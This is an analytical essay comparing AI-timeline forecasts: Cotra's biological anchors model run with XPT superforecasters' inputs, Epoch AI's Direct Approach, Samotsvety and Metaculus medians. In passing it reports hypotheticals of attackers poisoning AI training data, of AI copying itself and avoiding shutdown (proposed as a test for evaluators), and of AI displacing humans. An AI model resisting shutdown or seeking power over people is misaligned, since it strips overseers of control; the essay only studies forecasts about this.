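The last column comes from the 5th and 95th percentiles that each participant gave along with a median. A typical superforecaster thought there was a 5% chance that the largest run of 2024 would cost more than $70 million. Some individuals will have given higher figures.

The first row overstates the importance of chip prices. Cotra's 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar is her 2022 revision, but the 46% comes from her 2020 model, which used 4 × 10^17 for 2025. The superforecasters' starting price was therefore slightly more favourable to early TAI than the 2020 model's price, which it replaced.

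### What the growth rates do by 2050

Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in spending over 25 years. Spending that doubles every 2.5 years doubles ten times in that period and grows about 1,000-fold, while spending that doubles every 8.4 years doubles three times and grows about eightfold.

| Growth from 2025 to 2050, ignoring any limits | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
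| Spending on the largest run | 1,024-fold | 8-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1,024-fold | 69-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 140-fold to 5,800-fold | 50,000-fold |

At the superforecasters' rate, the cost of a $35 million run grows to about $275 million by 2050 and reaches $1 billion, Cotra's figure for 2025, in about 2065. Cotra's largest run in 2050 would cost about $510 billion, because the GDP cap keeps it below $1 trillion.

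Cotra's 2020 inputs therefore allow a run in 2050 with roughly 16,000 times as much computation as the superforecasters' inputs do, before counting any algorithmic gains. Her bigger budget accounts for a factor of about 1,900 and her cheaper chips for a factor of about nine. This fits Hadshar's finding that the doubling time of spending was the biggest reason for the different results and that the halving time of chip prices also contributed a lot.

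Although the superforecasters forecast faster algorithmic progress, this doesn't make up much of the difference. The likely reason is that Cotra capped the total gain from better algorithms, so most of a 50,000-fold improvement would have no effect in her model.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2052 |
| Superforecasters' median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
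| Superforecasters', most favourable to early TAI | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters', least favourable to early TAI | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Even the superforecasters' most favourable inputs give lower probabilities than Cotra's do. Hadshar treats the last two rows as roughly a 90% confidence interval. The true interval is probably narrower, because spending, chips and algorithms would all have to be extreme in the same direction to reach either end.

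Experts' forecasts of the inputs were generally about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but produced similar results. The exception was the experts' most favourable inputs, which gave a 51% chance by 2050, the only XPT result above Cotra's. Between 14 and 21 experts answered these questions, and only five or six of them specialised in AI. The experts started the tournament with much higher spending forecasts than the superforecasters, then lowered them after discussion.

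### 2080 or 2090

Hadshar's companion post on AI timelines, which she published three days earlier, puts the median with superforecasters' inputs at about 2080. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* uses 2090. None of the posts explains the difference.

The published probabilities fit a median of 2090 better than one of 2080. The model gives 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in 2088. For the median to be 2080, the probability would have to rise 15 points in the 2070s and then only 10 points over the next twenty years. It took the twenty years before 2070 to rise 15 points, so such a fast rise in the 2070s would be odd. The 2080 figure may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation, or it may be loosely rounded.

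Both dates are for when the computation becomes affordable, and they are decades later than 2060, the superforecasters' own median for advanced AI. They don't contradict that median, because the XPT question is about a system that can pass four tests, and a superforecaster could easily think that such a system needs far less computation than one that transforms the economy.

### Mismatched questions and real disagreements

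Some of the differences between the inputs arose because Cotra and the XPT participants were answering different questions.

Chip prices are the clearest case. Cotra raised her FLOP-per-dollar figure in 2022 for three reasons. A newer chip, Nvidia's A100, offered two to three times as much computation per dollar as the one she had used. Large companies paid only a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed. Developers had also learned to use about half of a chip's theoretical capacity, up from a third. Together these corrections multiply the figure by 6 to 13.5, and her revised figure was 9.5 times the original.

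The XPT question asked for a chip's retail price at release, so bulk discounts didn't count. Hadshar thinks the discount explains most of the difference between 3.8 × 10^18 and 7 × 10^17. A discount of two to three times would still leave a factor of two or three, much of which is probably due to old data. One XPT team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty figures, and that many forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and so predicted future prices worse than those already available.

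The forecasts of the halving time for chip prices also differ partly because they cover different chips. Cotra expected a sixfold gain from deep-learning chips, roughly threefold from cheaper communication between parts of the chip and twofold from less precise arithmetic, while the XPT question was about processors in general. If the whole sixfold gain falls between 2025 and 2050, removing it lengthens Cotra's halving time over that period from 2.5 years to about 3.4, more than half of the way to the superforecasters' 4.1.

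The remaining difference looks like a real disagreement about later decades. Cotra gave heavy weight to new technologies such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current. XPT teams discussed the same technologies but put more weight on physical limits, scarce materials and the possibility of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

The $1 billion and $35 million figures for the largest run are also closer than they look. Cotra expected spending to double about every six months and reach $1 billion in 2025, which implies only about $250 million for 2024, the year in the XPT question. She also expected the largest runs to be secret and two to eight times as expensive as the largest public ones. The XPT rules counted secret runs, but Hadshar could not tell whether participants had taken them into account. Some participants gave secrecy as a reason for a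 lower forecast, which suggests that they thought unpublished runs didn't count. If the $35 million refers only to public runs, the equivalent figure for all runs is $70 million to $280 million.

No such adjustment closes the gap between spending that doubles every 2.5 years and spending that doubles every 8.4. Many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a large technology company could raise if it wanted to. Teams with low forecasts noted that the largest training runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text might keep language models small.

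Using a single doubling time also hides the slowdown the superforecasters expected. In the comments on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* (2023), a critic passed on a correction from one of the tournament's organisers, who had put the median forecast for the cost of the largest run in 2030 at $100 million. From $35 million in 2024, that is a doubling every four years. The forecast for 2050 was about $300 million, which makes the doubling time after 2030 nearly 13 years. With a constant doubling time of 8.4 years, the largest run in the model costs less than $60 million in 2030, well below the superforecasters' median. After 2050, spending in the model grows faster than the superforecasters expected for the 2030s and 2040s.

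Cotra's spending forecast also depends on a condition that the XPT question lacks. She asked what a company would spend if it had already spent $1 billion on one training run and saw a chance to build a transformative model. XPT participants forecast actual spending, whether or not any company had such a chance. A superforecaster who thinks TAI is far beyond reach will expect companies to stop increasing their budgets, but might expect them to spend far more if a $10 billion run looked likely to produce TAI.

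Combining one person's training requirement with another's budget is risky because a forecaster's views on the two may be linked. A commenter on Hadshar's assessment observed that forecasters who believed in a lower requirement would probably also forecast higher spending. Some XPT teams expected spending to stay low because better algorithms and cheaper chips would reduce the need for it. Someone who doubted those improvements might have forecast bigger budgets. The exercise takes the median answer to each question separately, so the resulting set of inputs may not match any one superforecaster's views.

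The comparison of forecasts for algorithmic progress means little because the questions differ so much. The XPT forecasts cover only ImageNet and end in 2030, while Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress towards TAI than on such narrow tasks. To check whether this mattered, Hadshar estimated that Cotra's adjustment lengthened the halving time by a factor of about 1.7 and applied the same factor to the superforecasters' figure. This raised their halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years but hardly changed the model's results, presumably again because of Cotra's limits on the total gain.

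### Hadshar's own choice of inputs

Hadshar, who had worked with the Forecasting Research Institute since November 2022, wrote her assessment in a personal capacity. She based it on arguments from Cotra and the XPT teams, plus some newer data, and did no separate research.

| Input | Hadshar's best guess | Whose forecast she thought more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 6 × 10^18 | Cotra |
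| Price halving time | 2.6 years | Cotra |
| Largest run by 2025 | $650m | Cotra |
| Spending doubling time | 3 years | Cotra |
| Algorithmic halving time | 1.3 to 2.3 years | Superforecasters |

These inputs give a 53% chance that the computation will be affordable by 2050, slightly more than Cotra's 46%. The chip figure extends an Epoch AI estimate that was already above both forecasts. For the largest run, she took the midpoint between Cotra's $1 billion and the more conservative $300 million that Cotra also gave. She shortened Cotra's algorithmic halving times by 35%, mainly because a 2022 study found that the computation needed for image classifiers was halving every nine months, compared with 13 to 16 months in Cotra's sources.

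She also doubted Cotra's reasoning about spending. She thought the Manhattan and Apollo projects indicated the most that anyone would spend, as did Cotra's assumption that companies would clearly see how much they could gain. She therefore lengthened the doubling time for spending from 2.5 to 3 years. She gave the superforecasters' figure almost no weight because GPT-4 had probably cost about $50 million in 2022, already more than their median for 2024.

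The superforecasters' early errors are a good reason to distrust their spending forecasts, because they reached their figures for both 2024 and 2050 by adding a little to current costs. The errors are a weaker reason to dismiss their long-run forecasts of chip prices, because the early mistakes there came largely from an outdated table. Hadshar nevertheless discounted both. If the price of computation takes four years to halve, as the superforecasters expected, her 53% would be lower.

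Hadshar did not adopt 53% as her own forecast for TAI. She had not formed a view on the training requirement and was reluctant to rely on a model whose results depend so much on its assumptions.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had reviewed the exercise, thought it missed most of the disagreement by leaving out the training requirement. He said the median would be about 2030 with a requirement distribution he considered reasonable and the rest of Cotra's inputs unchanged. Hadshar accepted that the other inputs matter little to someone with Kokotajlo's view, but pointed out that they move the median by about forty years for someone who accepts Cotra's distribution. Another commenter disagreed with both, arguing that the superforecasters' forecast of nearly flat spending would noticeably delay even Kokotajlo's date.

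A rough calculation supports this last point, although the delay is much shorter than forty years. If spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every 2.5 years from Cotra's 2020 inputs for 2025, the largest run in 2030 has about 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP of effective compute. With the superforecasters' inputs, the largest run reaches that size in about 2035, or in 2039 with the slower algorithmic rate from Hadshar's check. The delay grows to decades when the compute requirement is large, because the two paths have more time to diverge.

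### The same exercise on Epoch AI's model

In *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar (2023) repeated the substitution a month later on Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. The XPT question on chip prices did not match any input in that model, so she replaced only the figures for spending and algorithmic progress. The model draws random samples, and each result is an average of five runs.

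| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | $60m (2023) | $35m (2024) | $60m (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.09 to 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
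| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth again made the most difference, followed closely by algorithmic progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* says that the XPT ranges for these two inputs don't overlap with Epoch AI's. But the experts' algorithmic progress forecasts fall entirely outside only the higher of the two default ranges in Hadshar's tables, 0.35 to 0.75. They overlap slightly with the range in the table above.

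Epoch AI set its starting budget with hindsight, using a 2023 estimate of GPT-4's cost. When the tournament ended in October 2022, outsiders didn't know how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4. Hindsight explains less of the difference in growth rates. Epoch AI had extended historical trends, so the superforecasters were in effect predicting that spending growth would slow sharply, to less than a third of the lowest rate in Epoch AI's range.

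The superforecasters predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did but slower progress than Epoch AI did, even though the forecasts came from the same ImageNet question. Their median, a halving every 1.6 years, is about 0.19 orders of magnitude a year, near the top of the range Hadshar entered. If the model centres its samples on the middle of that range, around 0.14, it uses slower progress than the superforecasters' median, and their inputs might give a date somewhat earlier than 2065.

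The choice of model affects the median arrival date almost as much as the choice of inputs. With superforecasters' inputs, the median is about 2090 in Cotra's model and 2065 in Epoch AI's Direct Approach. This 25-year gap arises because the models have different training requirements and because Hadshar could replace the chip prices only in Cotra's model. By comparison, switching from Epoch AI's default inputs to the superforecasters' moves the Direct Approach median by 29 years.

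### Why the superforecasters' direct answer was so much lower

In the post-tournament survey, superforecasters' median direct estimate of the chance of TAI by 2070 was 3.8%. Cotra's model gives 35% with their inputs, and the Direct Approach gives 53%.

The survey's growth threshold of 15% is lower than Cotra's, but its question is more demanding in that it required the growth to have happened. Her model gives the chance that a developer can afford the computation.

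A delay between affordable computation and growth can't explain the difference by itself. If the delay were 20 years, growth by 2070 would require the computation to be affordable by 2050. With the superforecasters' inputs, the chance of that is 20%, still about five times their direct answer of 3.8%. If they accepted the model and saw no other route to TAI, their answers would imply that they expected affordable computation to lead to such growth by 2070 only about one time in nine (3.8% out of 35%).

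With Cotra's own inputs, her model gives about a 59% chance that a developer could afford the computation for TAI by 2070, based on a straight line between its published results. The superforecasters' inputs lower that to 35%. When surveyed, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI that can replace all labour by 2070, and a 3.8% chance of the growth itself. So even if Cotra had persuaded them to accept her chip prices and budgets, they might still have given TAI a low probability.

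The percentages come from different groups, since about 30 superforecasters supplied the model's inputs and 78 answered the survey. The model still gives 35% when Hadshar uses only the inputs of people who also took the survey. Dropouts are therefore less likely to have distorted the model's result, but this check doesn't show how those 30 people answered the survey's question about TAI.

Some of the fall from 35% to 13% probably reflects doubts about the model itself. Hadshar thought, based on the tournament discussions, that participants were unlikely to accept its assumptions, especially the training requirement distribution. A superforecaster might believe that training TAI takes far more computation than Cotra allowed for, or that no amount of computation would be enough without a new idea. Both beliefs are compatible with the inputs superforecasters gave, and no XPT question could be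 used to distinguish them.

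## Why superforecasters gave later dates

Hadshar sorted the arguments in the superforecasters' team summaries from the 2022 tournament (XPT) into reasons for earlier and later dates. These arguments are more informative than the superforecasters' forecasts of chip prices and budgets, which don't show whether they thought large training runs would be enough to produce advanced AI.

The summaries rarely give the number of people who held a view, and they don't show how many years it added to anyone's date. Some of the arguments come from questions about AI catastrophes, where they support a low estimate of risk rather than a late date. The mixed teams included experts, so not every argument came from a superforecaster.

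### Doubts about the technology

At least seven teams recorded doubts that researchers could reach AGI by training larger versions of existing systems. One expected AGI to require at least one paradigm shift and probably a few. Another called current research a "dead end for AGI". Forecasters who think AGI requires new ideas can't get a date from trends in chips and spending, because those trends don't show when someone will have the ideas.

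One team added that earlier approaches to machine learning had also improved quickly before reaching a limit. Growth that eventually levels off often follows an S-curve:

K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date when growth starts to slow. Long before t₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(r(t − t₀)). The data up to now can therefore fit both a low ceiling that AI will reach soon and a high one that it will reach much later. This is a good reason to be uncertain, but not to choose a late date in particular, because AI could pass the tournament's four tests before growth starts to slow.

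Some forecasters accepted that AI would keep improving at individual tasks but expected generality to be much harder. The successes of 2022 were in areas with a lot of training data, and one team pointed out that most human behaviour isn't digitised. Another team replied that DeepMind's Gato already used a single network for very different tasks, including playing Atari games and controlling a robot arm. Gato showed that one system could do unrelated things, but DeepMind had trained it on examples of those tasks, so it is weaker evidence against the worry about data.

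Other forecasters expected the last few per cent of the problem to take longest. One team gave the example of driverless cars, where the first 90% seemed to take about 10% of the work. If AI research was at the same point in 2022, it needed ten times as much total work as researchers had done by then. Total work would reach that level in about 2039 if it doubled every five years, and in about 2055 if it doubled every ten. The argument therefore supports a date near 2060 only if research grows fairly slowly.

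The worry about data came from DeepMind's finding in 2022 that developers had been making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. According to Hadshar, one team concluded that there wouldn't be enough text to properly train models with more than about 100 billion parameters. A forecaster on another team agreed that text might run short but doubted the problem would last, because developers could turn to video.

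The main reply to these doubts was that AI had recently reached milestones earlier than expected. One team argued that researchers had repeatedly set tasks that seemed impossible and then achieved them within a decade or two, and that a system might pass the four tests by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another team warned that most of its members might be drastically underestimating progress.

### Seventy-five years or the last two

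One team thought its members disagreed mainly about how much history to consider. A few had medians within ten years, based on AI models from the previous year or two. The others looked back over about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn the long view into a probability. It treats every year of AI research as an attempt that failed. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m years is

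m / (n + m + 1)

Counting from 1956, the usual starting date for the field, AI research had gone 66 years without success by 2022. The rule then gives a chance of success of about 11% by 2030 and 29% by 2050, reaching 50% in 2089. But it also gives AI research a 50% chance of success in its first year, which is absurd. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model corrects this and can also count attempts by the number of researchers or the amount of computation. Epoch AI reports the model's results as 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100.

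The superforecasters don't seem to have used such a rule. They gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, nearly four times Davidson's figure, so most of them must have given a lot of weight to something other than past failures. But they gave only 1% for 2030, well below Davidson's 6%, probably because they thought the AI systems of 2022 were still far from AGI and had some doubt about how quickly Bostrom would acknowledge it.

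### Money, war and the end of the world

Several teams argued that spending on AI training couldn't keep growing at its recent pace. One cited a projection that, if the trend measured in 2018 continued, the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could afford. Cotra could fully accept this argument, since she expected the largest run to cost only $1 billion in 2025 and spending to grow more slowly after that. She disagreed with the superforecasters about how soon growth would slow and by how much.

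Some reasons for low spending forecasts don't imply that AI will be delayed. One team thought developers might switch to systems made of many parts, each trained in a small experiment, while their total spending rose a good deal. A forecaster who expected this would give a low figure for the largest single training run, and Cotra's model would then produce a later date, even though the forecaster wasn't predicting a delay.

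The teams also listed events outside AI that could slow it down, such as a recession, new laws or deliberate restraint. One member thought that governments, criminals and protesters would attack AI systems, for instance by poisoning their training data. Another cited Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a simulation whose operators might not allow AGI. Fighting over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, but one team noted that a war might also speed up AI by starting an arms race.

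The risk of catastrophe explains the late end of the forecasts better than it explains the median. One team put the long-run chance of human extinction above 5%, so the late end of its range was "never". If the superforecasters gave a 5% chance to a disaster that prevents advanced AI, excluding that possibility would move their median from 2060 to about 2058 or 2059.

Some reasons apply only to the tournament's question. Some forecasters doubted that anyone would bother to run all four tests, and one team added that an AGI might change the world so much that nobody could run them. The XPT question, unlike the one on Metaculus, required the system to have been tested, so a delay in testing would make the correct answer later.

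### What each reason would delay

| Reason | What it would delay | Whether Cotra could accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up current methods won't be enough | Building the system | Only in part, since she gave this a low probability |
| Generality and the last few per cent are hard | Affordability if more computation helps, otherwise building | Yes, as a higher training requirement |
| Training data run out | Building | Yes, as a delay in the near term |
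| Spending can't keep growing | Affordability | Yes, but she expected the slowdown later |
| Four abilities in one system, and nobody runs the tests | Mostly the question's resolution | Yes, because TAI requires no tests |
| War or recession | Affordability and building | Yes, as events outside the model |
| Regulation | Building and release | Yes, as a delay in the near term |
| Catastrophe | Everything | Yes, as an event outside the model |
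| Earlier AI predictions came too soon | No particular step | Yes, as a reason for wider uncertainty |

The doubt about scaling is the most damaging to Cotra's model. She gives a 10% chance that training takes more computation than any of her anchors implies. Raising that chance to 25% lowers her probability of affordable computation from 46% to 38% by 2050 and from 78% to 65% by 2100. Raising it to 50% lowers the probabilities to 26% and 43% and moves the median beyond 2100. A superforecaster could therefore accept all her figures for chips, budgets and algorithms and still think that TAI probably won't arrive this century.

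The same doubt is a weaker explanation for why superforecasters gave 2060 as the date when an AI would pass four tests. They expected this within 38 years, so most of them must have thought that current methods could get that far or that somebody would find better ones in time.

### Which predictions to trust

Several teams mistrusted early dates because past forecasters had been wrong. Their favourite example was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who had wrongly predicted that many technologies would arrive by 2019. One team cited a study suggesting that Metaculus users also tend to expect technology too soon, although few of the site's AI questions had resolved by 2022.

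Another team argued that forecasters without strong arguments of their own should defer somewhat to Kurzweil and Cotra, who had spent a long time on the subject, and to Metaculus, which had a good general record. This is sensible advice for a newcomer, but agreement between Cotra and Metaculus is weaker evidence than it looks, because many forecasters had read her report.

Past errors can't by themselves show whether AGI is five years away or fifty, because until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed will have been wrong. One team nevertheless cited the general optimism of predictions to justify forecasts of nearly 0% by 2030, 15% to 40% by 2050 and about 70% by 2100 on the Bostrom question. At the other extreme, another team's summary included a forecast of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050.

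### Samotsvety's earlier dates

Not all skilled forecasters give late dates. Most members of the forecasting team Samotsvety earned their places through accurate forecasts on public sites, and a few are also superforecasters (Samotsvety 2022). In January 2023, eight members gave average probabilities of 31% for AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

Samotsvety (2023) also published the eight individual forecasts. Their median dates run from 2034 to 2060 and average 2041, but two late dates pull the average up. The median of the eight dates is 2038, which is the fairer comparison with the XPT because the tournament's results are also medians. The member with the latest date, 2060, matched the XPT superforecasters' median but gave a 23% chance of AGI by 2030, while the superforecasters gave 5% by 2035.

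Samotsvety's members took seriously the XPT teams' worry that outside events could delay AGI. They thought AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan, which would raise their probability from 31% to about 37%. Two members gave no date by which AGI would be 90% likely, because they thought a catastrophe might prevent it forever. Yet those two had the earliest medians in the group, 2034 and 2035. War and catastrophe therefore can't be the main reason Samotsvety and the XPT teams disagreed.

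Different definitions can't be the main reason either, because a Samotsvety forecast made before the January one used almost the same definition as the survey after the XPT. The January forecast was about passing an adversarial Turing test, but Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023) explained in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* that members were to forecast the spirit of this definition rather than its exact wording, since judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had become economically important. It is therefore hard to say exactly which event each member had in mind.

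| Event | Samotsvety | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI cheaply replaces human labour, or an equally profound change | 32% within 20 years, 73% by 2100 (11 people, September 2022) | 13% by 2070 (78 people, November 2022 to February 2023) |
| AI passes a hard Turing test (Samotsvety) or four tests (XPT) | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 (8 people, January 2023) | 5% by 2035, 50% by 2060 (32 to 34 people, October 2022) |

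A straight line between Samotsvety's two figures in the first row gives about 52% by 2070, four times the superforecasters' 13%. The release of ChatGPT doesn't explain this gap, because Samotsvety made its forecast before the release and most of the survey period came after it.

Selection probably matters more. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, and members chose whether to take part in the AI forecasts. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The group checked for this by looking separately at five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before joining. These five gave AGI a 26% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 77% chance by 2100, compared with 32% and 73% for all 11 members. The differences are small, but five people are too few to show whether selection affected the forecasts, and members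 with no links to the movement may still have taken part because AI interested them.

Recruitment through AI channels can attract people who expect AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters, most of whom came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Two more years of progress may explain part of that optimism, but a general call for skilled forecasters would probably not have produced such an early date.

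Samotsvety's members had also studied AI more than a typical superforecaster. Most had at least read Joe Carlsmith's report on the risk of power-seeking AI, while some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation, and the group discussed it section by section over several weeks. About five had some technical experience. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also contrasts the group's deeper engagement with the XPT superforecasters' lack of expertise. But people who study AI together also share sources, and the member who compiled the 2022 forecasts gave more weight to Cotra and Carlsmith than to Samotsvety's own combined forecast. The group's early dates are therefore not an independent check on Cotra's.

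Between September 2022 and January 2023, members gave less weight to historical base rates and more to how AI might progress year by year. They had also spent more time using the latest systems. A straight line between their January figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about a 50% chance by 2042, up from 32% in September, although the change of definition may explain some of that rise. Epoch AI considers the move away from base rates a large factor. Time spent on AI may have led members to earlier dates by changing the kind of evidence they trusted.

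Samotsvety's strong record can't show which group was right, because it comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year. When a commenter asked for short-range AI forecasts as a check, Yagudin replied that he had written down some expectations about the next language models but didn't intend to publish them there. Samotsvety's January 2023 estimate of when AGI will arrive appears to be its latest joint one, and 80,000 Hours still uses it.

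### Two months of arguing with the other side

If superforecasters gave late dates because they hadn't spent enough time on AI, longer discussion should have changed their minds. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested something close to this for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

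By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither had changed its forecast much. The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Participants may have been unusually hard to persuade, since the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. The result still counts against the idea that superforecasters would have agreed with the specialists if they had heard the arguments properly.

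The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. So these sceptics did not think human-level AI was impossible or centuries away. The groups could still differ widely on timing within the century, for example if one expected such AI in 2040 and the other in 2080.

Participants also gave the year when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the long gap that sceptics expected between powerful AI and displacement as a topic for further research. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and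 that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. A commenter found the displacement question hard to interpret because it might include a future in which people willingly follow the advice of trustworthy AI.

This fits the survey after the XPT, in which superforecasters thought AGI was much more likely than explosive economic growth. Much of their disagreement with Cotra may be about how much, and how quickly, a very capable system would change the world. That can't explain why they expected a system that passes four tests to arrive decades later than others did, because a system could pass the tests without changing the world.

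The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they were less willing than the concerned group to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Cotra's model is one such argument, going from synapses to training costs to company budgets to a date. A sceptic might not object to any particular step and still give the conclusion little weight, believing that long arguments about the future often go wrong somewhere. That would help explain why superforecasters' direct answers about TAI were so much lower than the results the model gave with their own inputs.

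Participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would show that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. General progress in AI's abilities was a poor candidate because both groups could fit it into their existing views. Sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

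Some superforecasters have since come to see AI as more important. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's later project, repeatedly asks participants how significant AI will be. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that their most common answer changed from "technology of the decade" in the first round, chosen by 38%, to "technology of the century" by the eighth, chosen by 43%.

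## How crowd and model dates moved from 2020 to 2022

Metaculus users and Ajeya Cotra both moved their dates earlier in 2022, Metaculus users mostly in April and Cotra in August. Published accounts of the Metaculus move conflict, but dates recorded at the time mostly resolve the conflict. The Decoder's spring 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* says the median for Metaculus's weakly general AI question fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 by spring 2022, and then to January 2026 by the time of the article. An XPT team quoted by Hadshar wrote in 2022 that the same median had moved six years closer that year.

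| When | Weak question | General question | Cotra, TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet open | – |
| August to November 2020 | 2032 | – | 2050 |
| January 2021 | 2035 | – | 2055 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | – |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | – |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 | – | – |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | – | – |
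| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 | – |
| August 2022 | – | – | 2040 |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | – |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – | – |

The median fell to 2032 within months of the question's opening, climbed to 2047 and then fell again. The Decoder's three dates fit the other readings, but on their own they make the decline look steady.

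The XPT team's figure of a six-year fall probably dates from the spring of 2022. It matches the first step of that year's fall in the Metaculus median, from 2042 to 2036, which Leong (2022) reported on 12 April in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. By the time the tournament was under way in June, the median had fallen nearly 14 years, to January 2029.

Several people who noted these dates called the question just "AGI", the term used in its title at the time. Leong's 2036 must belong to the weak question, because the general question's median was still in the 2050s that spring. The 2035 in the table comes from *AMA* (Cotra, 2021), where a reader asked Cotra a question and called 2035 the date for "fully general AI". Another reader replied by pasting in the weak question's four tests.

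Metaculus opened the general question on 23 August 2020, and its early history is harder to reconstruct. The XPT team reported a median of 2042 after a fall of 15 years, which gives some support to The Decoder's figure of mid-2057 for spring 2022. The fall was not steady either, as the median was June 2036 on one day in July 2022 and July 2043 in September.

### The swings before the fall

The weak question's opening median of 2050 came from about 20 people, so it is poor evidence of what the wider crowd believed in early 2020. Those first forecasters could also have anchored on the two expert surveys cited in Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). In one, half the researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040. The other's middle range ran from 2040 to well past 2100. A first guess of 2050 is ten years later than the first survey's date and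 within the second's range.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020, after the question's opening median and before the median fell to its low of 2032. The release could plausibly have caused the fall, but so could new forecasters joining a question that had started with so few.

The rise to 2047 is harder to explain. A forecast should move a little later whenever a period passes without AGI. Suppose the crowd in August 2020 had given a 4% chance of AGI by October 2021. Once that period passed without AGI, the new median would be the date by which the old forecast reached 52%, because 4% + 0.5 × 96% = 52%. That might account for a year or so of the 15-year move.

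A commenter on Leong's post wondered whether forecasters had been disappointed that OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4. The median for the general question also drifted later through 2021, but a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* pointed out that 2021 was not a bad year for the idea that larger models would keep improving. So the crowd may have moved its dates later in a year when the evidence supported earlier ones.

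In the same discussion, a straight line fitted to a plot of the general question's median showed it falling by an average of 5.5 years per calendar year, a rate at which it would have met the calendar date in October 2025. Somebody then fitted a line to only the data from 2022 onwards and got a fall of 16 years per year, with AGI arriving on 31 October 2023. The slope depended almost entirely on whether the fit included the rise in 2021.

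### April 2022

*Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called the April fall in the weak question's forecast the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history and linked it to three releases. Google had announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. DeepMind had published Chinchilla, a model and paper showing that developers could get better results from the same amount of computation by training smaller models on more text.

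All three appeared within about ten days, just before the fall, so the timing fits. It's much less clear that they justified a move of ten years. The article's author thought there had been four or five equally exciting advances in the previous decade, yet these three had cut the forecast wait from 20 years to 10. They also weren't equally relevant to the question. PaLM was relevant to the tests of conversation and language, but none of the four tests involves making a picture.

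A survey of machine-learning researchers from the same year suggests that forecasters didn't have to move their dates by a decade in response to the papers. The XPT team also noted that the median wait for human-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys had shrunk from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022. Six of those eight years are just the time between the surveys, so the date itself moved only from 2061 to 2059.

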